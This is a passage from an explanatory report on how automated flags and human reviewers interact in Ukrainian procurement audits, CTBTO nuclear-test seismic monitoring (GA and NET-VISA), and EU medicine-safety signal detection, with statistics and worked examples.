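The example also shows a weakness in counting indicators. Two of the indicators describe the same act, since a council that rejects two out of three bidders has also rejected everyone except the winner. If they had counted as one, the tender would have started in the third tier. Order 476 does not adjust for such overlap, so adding a near-duplicate indicator to the list raises the priority of every purchase that triggers both.

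Suppose a hospital tender worth UAH 400 million triggers a single medium-priority indicator, for an obviously inflated expected value. The tender would have no tier, while a small purchase with two low-priority indicators would be in the fifth tier. An auditor who finds the hospital's prices suspicious could still open a monitoring, but would probably have to rely on signs the auditors found themselves.

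### From the first question to a fine

Once monitoring starts, the auditors have 15 working days to complete it. They can ask the buyer questions, and the buyer must answer with explanations and documents. The audit body then signs a conclusion and publishes it in Prozorro.

The indicators cannot prove what the auditors find in their conclusion. In the boiler case, the auditors have to compare the two rejected bids with the tender's conditions. If both firms left out a compulsory document, the council may have been right to reject them, which would mean that a lawful decision triggered two of the three original indicators.

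If a violation is recorded in the conclusion, the buyer can correct it or challenge the conclusion in court. If the buyer does neither, the responsible official could be fined, but only for violations listed in Article 164-14 of the Code of Administrative Offences. Auditors can demand that buyers correct other violations, but TI Ukraine notes that it may not be possible to penalise anyone for them.

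The law leaves some doubt about what happens after a buyer corrects a problem. In February 2026, the Constitutional Court of Ukraine received a complaint that auditors have no duty to reply when a buyer reports a correction. On 12 March, the court declined to open the case (*Ухвала Третьої колегії суддів Другого сенату Конституційного Суду України*, 2026).

Many violations may never be corrected. An earlier analysis by TI Ukraine found that buyers had fully corrected only 39 percent of confirmed violations and partly corrected 0.7 percent. There was no information about the rest, so the true share may be higher. Auditors ordered a field inspection in only 6.5 percent of the cases in which monitoring had confirmed a violation. According to TI Ukraine, the European Commission also found in 2025 that few detected violations led to effective correction, particularly in large contracts.

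### Which warnings opened cases

TI Ukraine's 2023 study used Prozorro data to count the monitorings that began on each ground. The percentages add up to more than 100 because some monitorings had several grounds.

| Ground | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors' own signs | 6,730 (67.6%) | 8,230 (79.3%) | 11,200 (93.9%) |
| Risk indicators | 1,990 (20.0%) | 1,030 (9.9%) | 169 (1.4%) |
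| Public authorities | 916 (9.2%) | 899 (8.7%) | 511 (4.3%) |
| Civic associations | 805 (8.1%) | 562 (5.4%) | 118 (1.0%) |
| Media | 93 (0.9%) | 18 (0.2%) | 6 (0.1%) |

The auditors relied more and more on their own selection and less on every outside source, human or machine. In two years, cases that began with a software indicator fell by 92 percent, those that began with media reports by 94 percent, and those that began with civic associations by 85 percent, so the decline was not specific to the software. Outsiders may also have sent fewer warnings after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. The figures cover only the warnings that led to a monitoring, so they cannot show whether this contributed to the decline.

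The category of auditors' own signs also includes cases prompted by bidders' letters and some prompted by software. The State Audit Service had a separate analytical tool that displayed triggered indicators. For January to October 2021, the tool listed 19,223 flagged tenders, while the official queue in Prozorro contained 3,084. When a tender appeared in the tool but not in the queue, auditors could not cite the indicator as their ground and had to cite signs they had found themselves. Flags therefore had more influence than the table suggests, though these figures are not enough to calculate how much more.

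TI Ukraine reports how often monitorings found a violation in each year, but not for each ground. The rate was 89 percent for monitorings that began in 2020, 78 percent for 2021 and 66 percent for 2022. Flags disappeared over the same period, but the fall in the rate doesn't suggest that they had been the better warnings. Even if every flagged case in 2020 had contained a violation, the rate among the others would have been 86 percent. If both rates had then stayed the same, losing the flags would have lowered the overall rate only to about 86 percent by 2022. Most of the fall must have another cause, such as worse selection by the auditors, more careful buyers or a change in what auditors counted as a violation.

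The auditors' freedom to choose what to monitor also led to some odd choices. On 19 May 2023 they gained the power to monitor direct contracts, which buyers sign without a tender. By 6 August, buyers had reported more than 691,000 such contracts, worth UAH 91.66 billion, and the auditors had opened 13 monitorings. One concerned five packs of breadcrumbs that cost UAH 65. TI Ukraine suggests that the regional office may have been trying out its new power.

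Fewer figures are public for later years. TI Ukraine's *Public Procurement 2025* reports that the service monitored nearly 11,000 purchases in 2025, with an expected value of UAH 229.5 billion. The European Commission's *Ukraine 2025 Report* (2025) covers the first year after Order 476. According to the summary in TI Ukraine's *Limited Progress in Public Procurement*, the Commission welcomed the new indicators but found that they still led to only a small proportion of monitorings. The summary gives no percentage, and no breakdown by ground seems to have been published for 2024 to 2026. Prozorro held the data for the earlier years, so someone could presumably produce one.

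The official annual report on procurement is of little help. Ukraine's supreme audit institution, the Accounting Chamber, reviewed the report for 2025 in *Звіт про результати аналізу щорічного звіту* (2026) and criticised the Economy Ministry for leaving out much of the analysis that the State Audit Service had supplied.

### Violations in 92 percent of checked tenders

TI Ukraine's earlier analysis found violations in 92 percent of the tenders that auditors had checked. Ivan Lakhtionov, who directs innovation projects at TI Ukraine, cautioned that the figure is not very informative, because auditors preselect tenders before they start official monitoring. The figure therefore does not show that nearly all Ukrainian tenders break the rules, or that the auditors' warnings are nearly always right.

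This is an extreme case of selective verification. Suppose buyers announce 250,000 tenders, and auditors check 10,000 of them, or 4 percent, and find violations in 9,200, or 92 percent of those checked. The share of all tenders with violations could then be anywhere from 3.7 percent, if all the unchecked tenders were clean, to 99.7 percent, if they all had violations.

The figure is also a poor guide to the precision of the initial warnings, because the statistics leave out suspicious tenders that an auditor looks into and drops before opening a monitoring. It combines all five grounds, so readers cannot tell from it whether indicators or people chose better.

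In 2022, the category of violation that auditors recorded most often was "other violations". It appeared in 43 percent of the monitorings that found a violation, and in 1,520 monitorings it was the only category. TI Ukraine examined 30 monitorings from spring 2023 in this category and found that many of the problems were formal. At least twelve buyers had failed to publish the justification for a purchase on time, and at least seven had entered the wrong product code, such as the code for sports services in general instead of the one for organising sports events. Auditors recorded the groundless rejection of a bid in only 61 monitorings in 2022, although they may have recorded other such rejections under a broader category.

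If most tenders contain some slip of this kind, auditors could pick tenders at random and still report a high violation rate. Counting only serious violations would better test how well auditors choose tenders, but the result would still depend on their own judgement, because the auditors who suspect a violation also decide whether there was one, unless the buyer goes to court.

Lakhtionov said the original idea was to select tenders at random, which would have shown how widespread violations were. But random selection is not one of the five grounds in Article 8. Auditors who wanted a control group like the one the US tax authority gets from random audits would apparently need a warning about each tender first, so the group would not be random.

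### When the rules changed and the indicators did not

The indicators in use before Order 476 date from October 2020, when the Finance Ministry approved them in Order 647. They had technical problems well before the invasion. In 2021, the State Audit Service asked the Prozorro enterprise three times why its official queue differed from the list in its analytical tool. Each time, the enterprise checked its system and found nothing wrong. It said that the queue changed constantly and followed the legal requirements.

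In July 2022, the service sent a longer list of complaints. Some indicators switched off as soon as the buyer signed a contract, so flagged tenders disappeared from the queue overnight. On average, 70 percent of the queue was made up of tenders that buyers had abandoned without formally closing. Other entries were purchases that auditors had already monitored or had no power to monitor.

Some indicators also misread the data. They ignored public holidays when calculating deadlines and misclassified building works as goods, or the reverse. They also missed the date on which a buyer had chosen the winner, because it appeared only in an attached document that the software could not read. An auditor would have spotted most of these errors at once, but only after opening the file.

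Resolution 1178 of October 2022 made matters worse by replacing much of the ordinary procedure with special rules for the period of martial law, which the 2020 indicators did not match. An indicator is a legal rule translated into code. If the government changes a deadline and nobody updates the code, the indicator flags buyers who are on time under the new rule and may miss those who are late. Auditors can notice the false alarms in their queue, but the missed violations don't appear there.

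Buyers also struggled with the new rules. In a sample of 29 monitorings from April 2023, TI Ukraine found at least three buyers whose tender documents cited the ordinary law or otherwise departed from the wartime resolution. Frequent rule changes can therefore increase violations when the software is least able to detect them.

The Accounting Chamber counted 14 open tenders under the ordinary procedure in 2025 and about 179,260 under the wartime rules. An indicator that checked only the ordinary procedure would have applied to just 14 open tenders that year.

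An indicator can also become useless because conditions have changed, even if its legal basis is still correct. Two of the eleven newer indicators concern purchases with a single bidder. According to the Accounting Chamber, about 146,600 of the wartime open tenders in 2025, or 82 percent, had only one bidder. If the indicators worked as their names suggest, they would have flagged more than 13 times as many tenders as the auditors monitored that year. Single bids are so common that flagging them does little to help auditors choose which tenders to monitor, even though a single bid may well be a sign of trouble.

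In its July 2022 letter, the State Audit Service called the problems urgent and asked for a fundamental review of how the software built the queue. The Prozorro enterprise replied in August that revising the indicators might not work while the rules kept changing, and the Economy Ministry proposed considering a review after martial law. The new order followed in September 2024, almost two years after Resolution 1178. By then the auditors had long been choosing nearly all their cases themselves. The outdated rules cannot fully explain this, because the indicators' share had already halved in 2021.

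### The law and the indicators in 2026

Under Order 476, if an indicator switches on incorrectly, the audit body informs the administrator of Prozorro in writing, and the administrator corrects the algorithm and reports back in writing. The audit body can also request a general review of the algorithms. The order sets no deadline for either task and has no procedure for cases where the auditors see a fault and the administrator does not, as happened in 2021.

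The auditors cannot monitor defence framework agreements or purchases through Prozorro Market, an electronic catalogue that accounted for 45 percent of competitive purchases in 2025. In its review of 2025, TI Ukraine concluded that monitoring still paid too little attention to risk, prevention and serious violations. The government has approved a plan to strengthen procurement oversight from 2025 to 2027.

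The indicators will soon have to follow a new law. Parliament adopted it on 27 May 2026, and President Zelenskyy has since signed it, as Melnychenko reported in *Zelenskyy has signed a law on public procurement*. According to TI Ukraine's *The Third Procurement Revolution* (2026), the law takes effect after nine months, which leaves time to write secondary rules and adapt Prozorro. Until spring 2027, the old law and its Article 8 continue to apply, together with wartime rules that the government has amended more than 45 times.

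The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE) warns in *Перехідний правовий режим у публічних закупівлях* (2026) that the old and new regimes will exist side by side during the changeover, and that a purchase's start date will determine which one applies. Two otherwise identical tenders could then be subject to different rules, and an indicator that ignored the start date would check one of them against the wrong law. Under Order 476, it is up to the auditors to request the necessary changes in writing. If they still take few of their cases from the indicators, they may be slow to notice the errors and have little reason to request corrections.

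## Nuclear test monitoring

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) runs a worldwide network of sensors to detect nuclear explosions. Software turns the sensor data into lists of events, most of them earthquakes. Analysts at the CTBTO's International Data Centre (IDC) in Vienna check every listed event, whereas Ukraine's auditors examine few of the purchases that software flags. The analysts reject a large share of the listed events and add others that the software missed.

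When analysts judge every flag, they remove one source of selective verification. It is still hard to know how many events both the software and the analysts miss, or to score a new program fairly against analysts who started from the old program's list.

### From ground motion to event lists

The network records waves in the ground, the oceans and the air. Software first examines each station's data separately. At a seismic station, it compares the signal's average strength over a short interval with its average over a longer one, and records a detection when the ratio passes a threshold. It also measures when the signal arrived and from which direction. Many detections are noise, as many as 90 percent according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013).

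The next step, network processing, identifies which detections at different stations came from the same event. *Perspectives of cross correlation in seismic monitoring at the International Data Centre* (2011) describes the method used by Global Association (GA), the IDC's established program for this step. GA covers the Earth with a grid of cells, with extra cells at depths where earthquakes have occurred. It assumes an event occurred in a cell, predicts when the waves would reach other stations, and searches for detections that fit. It then resolves conflicts between overlapping events and keeps the events that meet set criteria. Stricter criteria would let through fewer false events but miss more real ones.

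The software repeats this step as more data arrive, and analysts review the third list.

| Product | Made by | Timing | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Event List 1 (SEL1) | software | within 1 hour | events from the primary seismic stations and the underwater stations |
| SEL2 | software | within 4 hours | adds auxiliary seismic stations and infrasound (sound too low to hear) |
| SEL3 | software | within 6 hours | adds data that arrived late |
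| Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) | analysts | target of 10 days now, 2 days once the treaty is in force | events that analysts confirmed and that meet stricter criteria |

CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis* gives the times for the three lists, and *25 Years of Seismic, Hydroacoustic, and Infrasound Data Analysis at the CTBTO* (Qorbani, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the targets for the bulletin. Another CTBTO article gives two, six and twelve hours for the lists and four to six days for the bulletin, perhaps because it describes a different period.

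Member states receive the automatic lists as well as the bulletin, so a government can see a flag several days before an analyst has checked it.

### What analysts do with an automatic event

Suppose SEL3 lists a small earthquake in the Pacific, with signals from Australia, Alaska and Kazakhstan. If all three fit, the analyst accepts the event, perhaps after adjusting a wave's recorded arrival time. If the Kazakh signal fits an earthquake in Afghanistan better, she removes it and looks for a signal from another station. If she finds one, she corrects the location; otherwise she rejects the event, because two seismic stations are not enough.

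Analysts sometimes have to correct the number of events, because the software may merge signals from two earthquakes into one event or split one earthquake into two events.

Analysts also add events that the software missed. Scanning tools flag possible events, and analysts search the recordings and unused detections for more. The results are also checked for accuracy and consistency.

Every event that analysts save goes into the Late Event Bulletin (LEB). The REB includes only some of these events. According to Qorbani and colleagues, an event needs at least three primary stations and a weight above 4.6 to qualify. The weight adds up the usable measurements, such as arrival times and directions, so a real but faint earthquake may appear in the LEB but not in the REB.

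### How much of the list changes

Qorbani and colleagues report that between June 1999 and May 2023 the automatic list, SEL3, contained 1.27 million events, the LEB 945,000 and the REB 760,000. The differences between these totals understate how much analysts changed, because additions offset rejections. Rambolamanana, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared the lists at the IDC and found that about 20 percent of LEB events were not in SEL3 and that analysts had added them by hand. If that share held for the whole period, analysts added about 189,000 events, kept about 756,000 from SEL3, and rejected or merged about 40 percent of the automatic list.

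The software looks worse when compared with the stricter bulletin. CTBTO says analysts' review reduces the number of events that meet its criteria by about half.

Estimates of how many events the software misses also depend on the method of comparison. For a week in March 2009, Arora and colleagues found that SEL3 missed 30 percent of LEB events, compared with the 20 percent reported in 2023. They counted an event as found only if the software placed it within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of the analysts' version. Rambolamanana and colleagues matched events by an identification number, which stays the same when an analyst moves the event. An event that the software placed more than 5 degrees from the analysts' location could count as missed by the first method and found by the second. The fall from 30 to 20 percent is therefore weak evidence that the software improved.

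Complete review is labor-intensive, and Qorbani and colleagues report that the number of events has grown much faster than the number of analysts. At least 20 percent of the workload exceeds the unit's capacity, and the unit often needs two outside helpers to deliver the bulletins on time.

### How NET-VISA builds an event

NET-VISA is a newer program for network processing. It looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections, using Bayes' rule:

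P(events | detections) ∝ P(events) × P(detections | events).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right is the prior, which is how plausible the events are before anyone looks at the data. Arora and colleagues estimated from past records that about 4.6 events occur per hour worldwide, and assumed that events become ten times rarer with each step up in magnitude. The second factor is how likely the stations would be to produce these detections if the events were real. It allows for noise, measurement errors and stations that fail to detect a wave.

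For each possible event, the program calculates a score, which compares the chance that the event happened with the chance that its detections are noise or the fading tail of an earlier signal:

score = prior × (how much better the event explains each detection than noise does) × (chance that each silent station would have missed it).

In a hypothetical case, the prior factor is 0.001, and three detections are each 30 times as likely if the event is real. The score is 0.001 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 27. A fourth station, which would detect 90% of such events, recorded nothing, so the score falls to 2.7. If a fifth station like it was also silent, the score falls to 0.27, and the program would delete the event because it deletes any that score below 1. Older methods typically ignore silent stations, so they would have counted only the evidence for the event.

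There are far too many combinations to try. NET-VISA starts by treating every detection as noise. For each detection, it then works back to a likely location by assuming that the detection is the first wave from an event at the surface. It tries out events around that point and keeps the best. It repeatedly reassigns detections among the events and tests small random changes in the events' location, depth, time and magnitude. Finally, it deletes events that still score below 1.

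A prior built from past earthquakes could undermine the treaty's purpose, because a secret test might take place where earthquakes are rare. Arora and colleagues therefore spread 0.1 percent of the location prior evenly over the whole Earth. Location hardly affects the score of a large explosion. When IDC staff ran NET-VISA on data from 2013, that year's North Korean test scored 821.5 on a logarithmic scale with a cut-off of zero. Its location contributed −12.7, compared with −4.4 for the most favourable location in the results. Location can matter more for weak events, which score closer to the cut-off. One earthquake north of New Zealand, detected at three stations, scored only 16.

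### NET-VISA against the older software

Arora and colleagues trained NET-VISA on two and a half months of data from 2009 and tested it on a separate week, for which the LEB contained 832 events. NET-VISA found 88.5 percent of them and SEL3 found 69.7 percent. NET-VISA therefore missed about 60 percent fewer events than SEL3, without adding false ones.

The comparison slightly favoured NET-VISA because it, unlike GA, could start an event from an auxiliary station's signal. NET-VISA found 17 of the 31 earthquakes deeper than 400 kilometres, while SEL3 found 20. This shortfall matters little for the treaty, since nobody can set off a bomb that deep.

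The IDC then ran both programs on the same detections for three months from June 2012 and compared the results with the REB. The percentages below are calculated from the counts that Arora and colleagues published.

| | GA (SEL3) | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Events listed | 12,458 | 13,575 |
| Matched an REB event | 5,921 | 6,814 |
| Did not match | 6,537 | 6,761 |
| REB events missed, out of 7,898 | 1,977 | 1,084 |
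| Precision | 48% | 50% |
| Share of REB events found | 75% | 86% |

Analysts would have had 224 more unmatched events to deal with, but 893 fewer missed events to find themselves. Arora elsewhere describes the improvement as a two- to threefold reduction in missed events. In these three months the reduction was 1.8-fold, or 2.2-fold after excluding 340 events that neither program could have matched because there were too few automatic detections.

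Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how serious each kind of error is. When IDC staff later chose how much recent data to train NET-VISA on, they treated a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. With that weighting, NET-VISA's error total in the 2012 trial was about a third lower than GA's.

NET-VISA did especially well on the aftershocks of the March 2011 earthquake in Japan. In 27.5 hours of data, 862 of its 876 events matched the REB, compared with 747 of GA's 1,208. Arora and colleagues suggest this was partly because many of the aftershocks were large enough for stations worldwide to detect.

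### When the benchmark starts from the software's list

These tests treat the analysts' bulletin as correct, but the analysts started from GA's list, SEL3. If a day had two real earthquakes, one that only GA found and one that only NET-VISA found, analysts would see the first in SEL3 and confirm it. The second would enter the bulletin only if someone noticed it independently. Otherwise, GA would get a perfect score, while NET-VISA would be marked down for one missed event and one false one.

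The early tests therefore favored GA, which makes NET-VISA's lead more convincing. But NET-VISA also had an advantage, because its developers trained it on LEB events from other weeks, which reflect what analysts tend to accept. And if analysts keep a doubtful event because it is already on the list (automation bias), their mistake enters the bulletin and counts as a success for the software.

Bulletins from denser regional networks provide an independent check. For the test week, a US bulletin listed 132 events in the continental United States. The analysts' bulletin, the LEB, included 3 percent of them (about 4), and NET-VISA included 14.4 percent (about 19). NET-VISA listed about 21 events there in total, so roughly nine in ten were real. Scored against the LEB, at least 15 of those real events would have counted as false alarms. Most were small, and their absence from the LEB does not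 show that analysts overlooked large explosions.

IDC analysts found the same problem when they re-examined three days of data that they had already reviewed. NET-VISA proposed 116 events that were not in the LEB, and the analysts accepted 42, of which only six were strong enough for the REB. The test was not blind, because the analysts knew that the candidates came from NET-VISA, but it shows that analysts can review every event on a list and still miss events that the list left out.

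Human analysts disagree with each other's bulletins too. The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR (1995) listed 207 events from its own sensors that were missing from the reviewed bulletin of a trial run for the global network. Its analysts believed all 207 were real, although the estimated locations could be off by several hundred kilometres.

Since January 2018, all analysts at the International Data Centre (IDC) have looked at NET-VISA's additional events after reviewing SEL3, the final automatic event list. Events that only NET-VISA found can now enter the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) more easily, which changes the benchmark for comparing NET-VISA with Global Association (GA). From July 2018 to July 2019, NET-VISA's list contained 86 percent of REB events and GA's contained 70 percent. About half of the events in each list had no match in the REB.

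It is also hard to say how many of the IDC's events come from the new program. In the 1,200 days after January 2018, the LEB contained 4.6 percent more events than in the 1,200 days before, or about seven more a day. Natural variation in earthquakes could account for some of the increase. On the other hand, if an analyst builds a missed event by hand before opening NET-VISA's list, the records attribute it to the analyst even when NET-VISA had found it too.

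Two teams could review the same days, one starting from GA's list and one from NET-VISA's, and pool the events that either team confirmed. Comparing the programs against this pooled list would favor neither, although the list would still omit events that both programs and both teams missed. The comparison would also mostly measure how well each program finds earthquakes, since there have been too few nuclear tests to score a program on explosions alone.

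### Current use and recent work

NET-VISA's role has grown slowly. In June 2023, Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues were still testing it in a setup that reproduced the whole operational pipeline. In September 2025, Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues wrote in *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA* that the IDC adds NET-VISA events to the Standard Event Lists. The word "adds" suggests that GA still runs alongside NET-VISA.

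Shashkin and colleagues want to train the program on five to ten years of data and keep the resulting settings for a year or more. Previously, the program re-estimated many settings every week from the last 60 days of data. Longer training should make the results more consistent, but the program may adapt less well to sudden changes, such as the extra noise that follows a large earthquake. They have also developed a new measure for comparing automatic bulletins with human ones. Any such measure will still favor one program if analysts start the human bulletin from that program's list.

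NET-VISA and GA both work only with detections that passed the first threshold, so neither can recover a faint signal that station processing missed. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) describes a method that would remove this limit by working on the raw recordings. The method can combine weak signals from several stations and recognise a waveform that resembles an earlier event's.

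The CTBTO is also considering other kinds of machine learning. A panel at its September 2025 conference discussed how to build machine learning and deep learning into its software (CTBTO, 2025). *HPC Workshop for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Chi, 2025) announced a further meeting on machine learning and high-performance computing for May 2026. Both sources are announcements and describe plans and questions rather than results.

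### Who decides what an event was

After analysts finish the Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB), software screens its events for signs of natural origin. Great depth rules out an explosion. Near a station, explosions usually produce large P-waves, which arrive first, and smaller S-waves, while earthquakes usually produce larger S-waves than P-waves. The software also compares waves that travel through the Earth with those that travel along its surface.

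Villagrán, Mialle and Graham, of the IDC, expect event screening to remove 32 percent of REB events. Another 35 percent are too small for the tests, 19 percent have too little data, and 14 percent are tested but not screened out. These last three groups, about two-thirds of reviewed events, stay in the Standard Screened Event Bulletin, so an event's presence there is very weak evidence of a nuclear test.

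The IDC gives states the data and bulletins but leaves them to judge what an event was. If the treaty were in force, a state that suspected a test could request an on-site inspection, citing data from the network, its own technical information or both. An automated flag or an analyst's confirmation would not be enough to send inspectors, because at least 30 of the 51 members of the Executive Council would have to approve the request.

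The treaty is not in force, so there is no Executive Council to hold such a vote. In November 2025, Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reported that 187 states had signed it and 178 had ratified it. It cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and nine of them had not yet done so. Until then, the network and the IDC operate provisionally (CTBTO, 2025), and the organisation practises inspections in field exercises.

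### The North Korean test of September 2017

At 03:30 GMT on 3 September 2017, seismic stations recorded a large event at North Korea's nuclear test site. North Korea said the same day that it had tested a hydrogen bomb. Under the timetable above, SEL1 was due by about 04:30, SEL2 by 07:30 and SEL3 by 09:30. After the country's 2009 test, the CTBTO sent states its first information at 02:24 GMT and updated it within two and four hours, according to Scoop's *Analysis Of The Announced DPRK Nuclear Test*. The CTBTO briefed states the same morning.

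An explosion that large was not difficult to detect. GA detected all six of North Korea's announced tests. NET-VISA had been producing a parallel list since July 2017, but only two analysts were using it, as an experiment.

A much smaller event, which seismologists attributed to an underground collapse, followed about eight minutes later. An analyst's judgement could matter more here, because signals from the second event could reach a station while those from the first were still fading, and software might classify them as part of the explosion's tail. An analyst would have to decide which signals belonged to which event, and whether the second had enough of them to count as a separate event.

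For the explosion itself, the analyst had to check the arrival times, add any missing signals and refine the location. The Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) could then give governments a reliable time, place and magnitude. Screening could show that the waves looked more like those of an explosion than those of an earthquake. But seismic waves alone cannot prove that an explosion was nuclear, so investigators also need radioactive traces.

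Governments decided for themselves that North Korea had conducted a nuclear test. They had its announcement and their own intelligence to draw on. On 11 September, the UN Security Council condemned the test and imposed new sanctions under its own powers, not the treaty's. No inspectors visited the site under the treaty, which was not in force and had never been signed by North Korea.

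## Medicine safety signals in the European Union

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) and national authorities watch for side effects that emerge after a medicine goes on sale. Doctors, pharmacists and patients report harm they suspect a medicine caused, and software searches the reports for medicines and symptoms that appear together unusually often. Staff cannot study every such pair in depth, as analysts at the nuclear test monitoring centre do with seismic events, because there are too many. EMA therefore treats a statistical flag as a reason to look closer. Several people must agree that the concern is worth pursuing before it can change a medicine's official warnings.

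### Counting suspicions

EudraVigilance is the EU's database of suspected side effects of medicines. By the end of 2025 it held nearly 17.9 million cases, according to EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). That year it received 1,765,581 reports on marketed medicines, including updates to earlier ones. Companies sent 86 percent of them, and national authorities sent the rest.

Each report is a referral, because somebody suspected the medicine. The software's flags therefore depend on human warnings far more than the tax and procurement flags do. The software cannot flag a side effect that nobody reports, however common it is.

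EMA produced 14,555 monitoring reports on 2,799 active substances in 2025 for its own staff and national authorities. Staff receive them every one, three or six months, depending on the substance. The statistics in the reports help staff decide which individual cases to read.

### The reporting odds ratio

Suppose the database holds a million cases. A hypothetical anxiety medicine appears in 1,000 of them, and 20 of those mention a seizure. Candore, Monzon and colleagues, in *The impact of mandatory reporting of non-serious safety reports to EudraVigilance*, describe how EMA sorts such cases into four groups:

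| | Seizure | No seizure |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety medicine | a = 20 | b = 980 |
| All other medicines | c = 4,000 | d = 995,000 |

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds of a seizure in the medicine's reports with the odds in all other reports:

ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = (a × d) / (b × c) = 19,900,000 / 3,920,000 ≈ 5.1.

With no association, the ratio would be around 1. Here, that would mean about four seizure reports instead of 20.

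A few reports can produce a high ratio by chance, so EMA uses the lower limit of the 95 percent confidence interval, which has a standard formula:

lower limit = exp[ln(ROR) − 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)].

The square root is about 0.226, which gives a lower limit of about 3.3. The smallest group has the most influence on the result. If the medicine had only 150 reports and three mentioned a seizure, the ratio would still be 5.1, but the lower limit would fall to 1.6. With one seizure in 50 reports, the lower limit would be 0.7, so chance could easily explain the excess.

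### Why a high ratio does not prove harm

The confidence interval accounts only for chance. The patient's illness or another medicine may instead have caused the event, as EMA's *Signal management* points out. If doctors often prescribe the anxiety medicine to people with epilepsy, its reports will contain many seizures even if the medicine doesn't cause them.

Publicity can have the same effect. Suppose the medicine had only four seizure reports, about the expected number, and a newspaper story then prompted doctors to report 16 older cases. The ratio would rise from 1.0 to 5.1 without any change in patients' health.

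A ratio of 5.1 also doesn't mean the medicine makes seizures five times as likely. The table leaves out everyone who took the medicine without a reported problem, so the 1,000 reports could come from 10,000 users or 10 million. The ratio is still informative. EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) cites research in which such ratios correlated with relative risks from epidemiological studies.

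Distorted reporting can also hide a problem. If thousands of people sued the maker of another medicine over seizures, and their claims raised c from 4,000 to 20,000 in a database of the same size, the anxiety medicine's ratio would drop to 1.0. To limit this effect, known as masking, EMA excludes litigation cases from the calculation but still considers them when it evaluates a signal, according to *Screening for adverse reactions in EudraVigilance* (Candore, 2016).

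### When the software flags a pair

Candore, who worked on EMA's data analysis, gives two conditions for a statistical flag. The lower limit of the ratio must be above 1, and there must be at least five reports of the pair, or three for substances on the additional monitoring list, which regulators watch especially closely. The 20 seizure reports would meet both conditions.

Raising the number of reports required for a flag removes many false flags and loses few real reactions. Requiring a higher reporting odds ratio (ROR) loses more real reactions for each false flag it removes, because some harmful medicines raise the risk of an event only slightly. The choice of thresholds matters more than the choice between the ROR and other statistical methods. Candore found that adjusting the ROR's thresholds could approximate the results of all the other methods.

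Some events are flagged even when the number of reports is not unusual. EMA keeps a list of designated medical events, which are serious and often result from medicines, and draws reviewers' attention to reports of them whatever the ratio. The software also highlights serious events in which a patient died. Both rules rest on clinical judgement about which events matter.

Fewer reports involve children than adults, so EMA recommends a lower minimum number of reports for children. The software also compares the ratio in children with the ratio in all other patients. A ratio of 6 in children and 2 in other patients would deserve attention even if the reaction were already well known in adults.

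### Statistical and clinical rules compared

To test the rules, EMA staff checked the flags against the side effects in each medicine's official product information. A flag counted as correct if the product information listed the reaction. Candore reported these results:

| Rule | Known reactions found | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| ROR, at least 3 reports | 40.6% | 11.0% |
| ROR, at least 5 reports | 35.6% | 15.3% |
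| Designated medical events | 19.1% | 15.4% |
| Serious events with a death | 40.9% | 5.4% |

The clinical list found fewer reactions than the ratio, as expected of a short list, but its precision was as good. It also found reactions that the five-report rule had missed. Among pairs which that rule had not flagged, the list had a precision of 14.2 percent, compared with 2.4 percent for the rule for deaths.

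The statistics miss so many known reactions partly because many of them have no reports to count. In later data from Candore and colleagues, only 7,256 of 37,154 known reactions had even one report. The three-report rule flagged 4,577 reactions, which is 12 percent of the full list but 63 percent of those with at least one report.

Reactions that came to light after a medicine went on sale are a more relevant test. Candore and colleagues' results for these show the cost of each threshold:

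| | At least 3 reports | At least 5 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 25,012 | 16,523 |
| Known reactions flagged | 757 | 693 |
| Share of known reactions flagged | 28.0% | 25.7% |
| Precision | 3.0% | 4.2% |

Requiring five reports instead of three avoids 8,489 flags but misses 64 more reactions, or about 133 fewer flags for each additional reaction missed. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long it takes to dismiss a flag and how dangerous the missed reactions are.

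In these precision figures, a flag for a real side effect that nobody has yet recognised counts as false, even though the purpose of screening is to find such effects. A flag for a reaction already in the product information counts as correct, although regulators usually learn nothing new from it. A similar problem arose with the seismic software when it found real events that were missing from the analysts' bulletin.

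Candore also compared the recommended combination of statistical and clinical rules with EMA's previous method. The number of highlighted pairs fell from 134,396 to 74,707, while the number of signals that passed EMA's first review rose from three to seven. The fall in workload is much clearer than the improvement in detection, because four more signals are weak evidence of a lasting improvement.

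The speed of statistical detection is harder to judge. In 2010, Alvarez and three colleagues used past EudraVigilance data to examine whether statistics could have given earlier warnings. EMA's record of the study describes a rule much like today's, with at least three reports and a lower confidence limit above 1, but for a slightly different ratio. EMA concludes in its addendum that statistical methods detect many reactions, though not all types, before other methods do. An earlier flag helps patients only if a reviewer picks it out. Researchers running a retrospective test already know which flag to look for, but a reviewer at the time would have seen it among thousands of others.

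### Signals from journals, regulators and companies

EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. Of these, 68 percent came from screening EudraVigilance, 27 percent from scientific literature, and 4 percent from other regulators, such as the US and Japanese authorities. In 2024, 76 percent came from EudraVigilance and 22 percent from the literature.

The 68 percent covers more than signals from the reporting odds ratio, because screening also includes designated medical events and deaths, and staff can pursue a pair that no rule has flagged. EMA doesn't publish outcomes by source, so nobody can tell from its figures whether a journal article is more likely than a database flag to lead to a warning.

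Companies used to have a separate route for reporting signals. From February 2018, those selling medicines on a pilot list had to screen EudraVigilance and notify regulators of signals they considered valid. By December 2025, regulators had received 61 notifications through this route. They judged 13 valid, and only one reached EMA's safety committee, in 2023.

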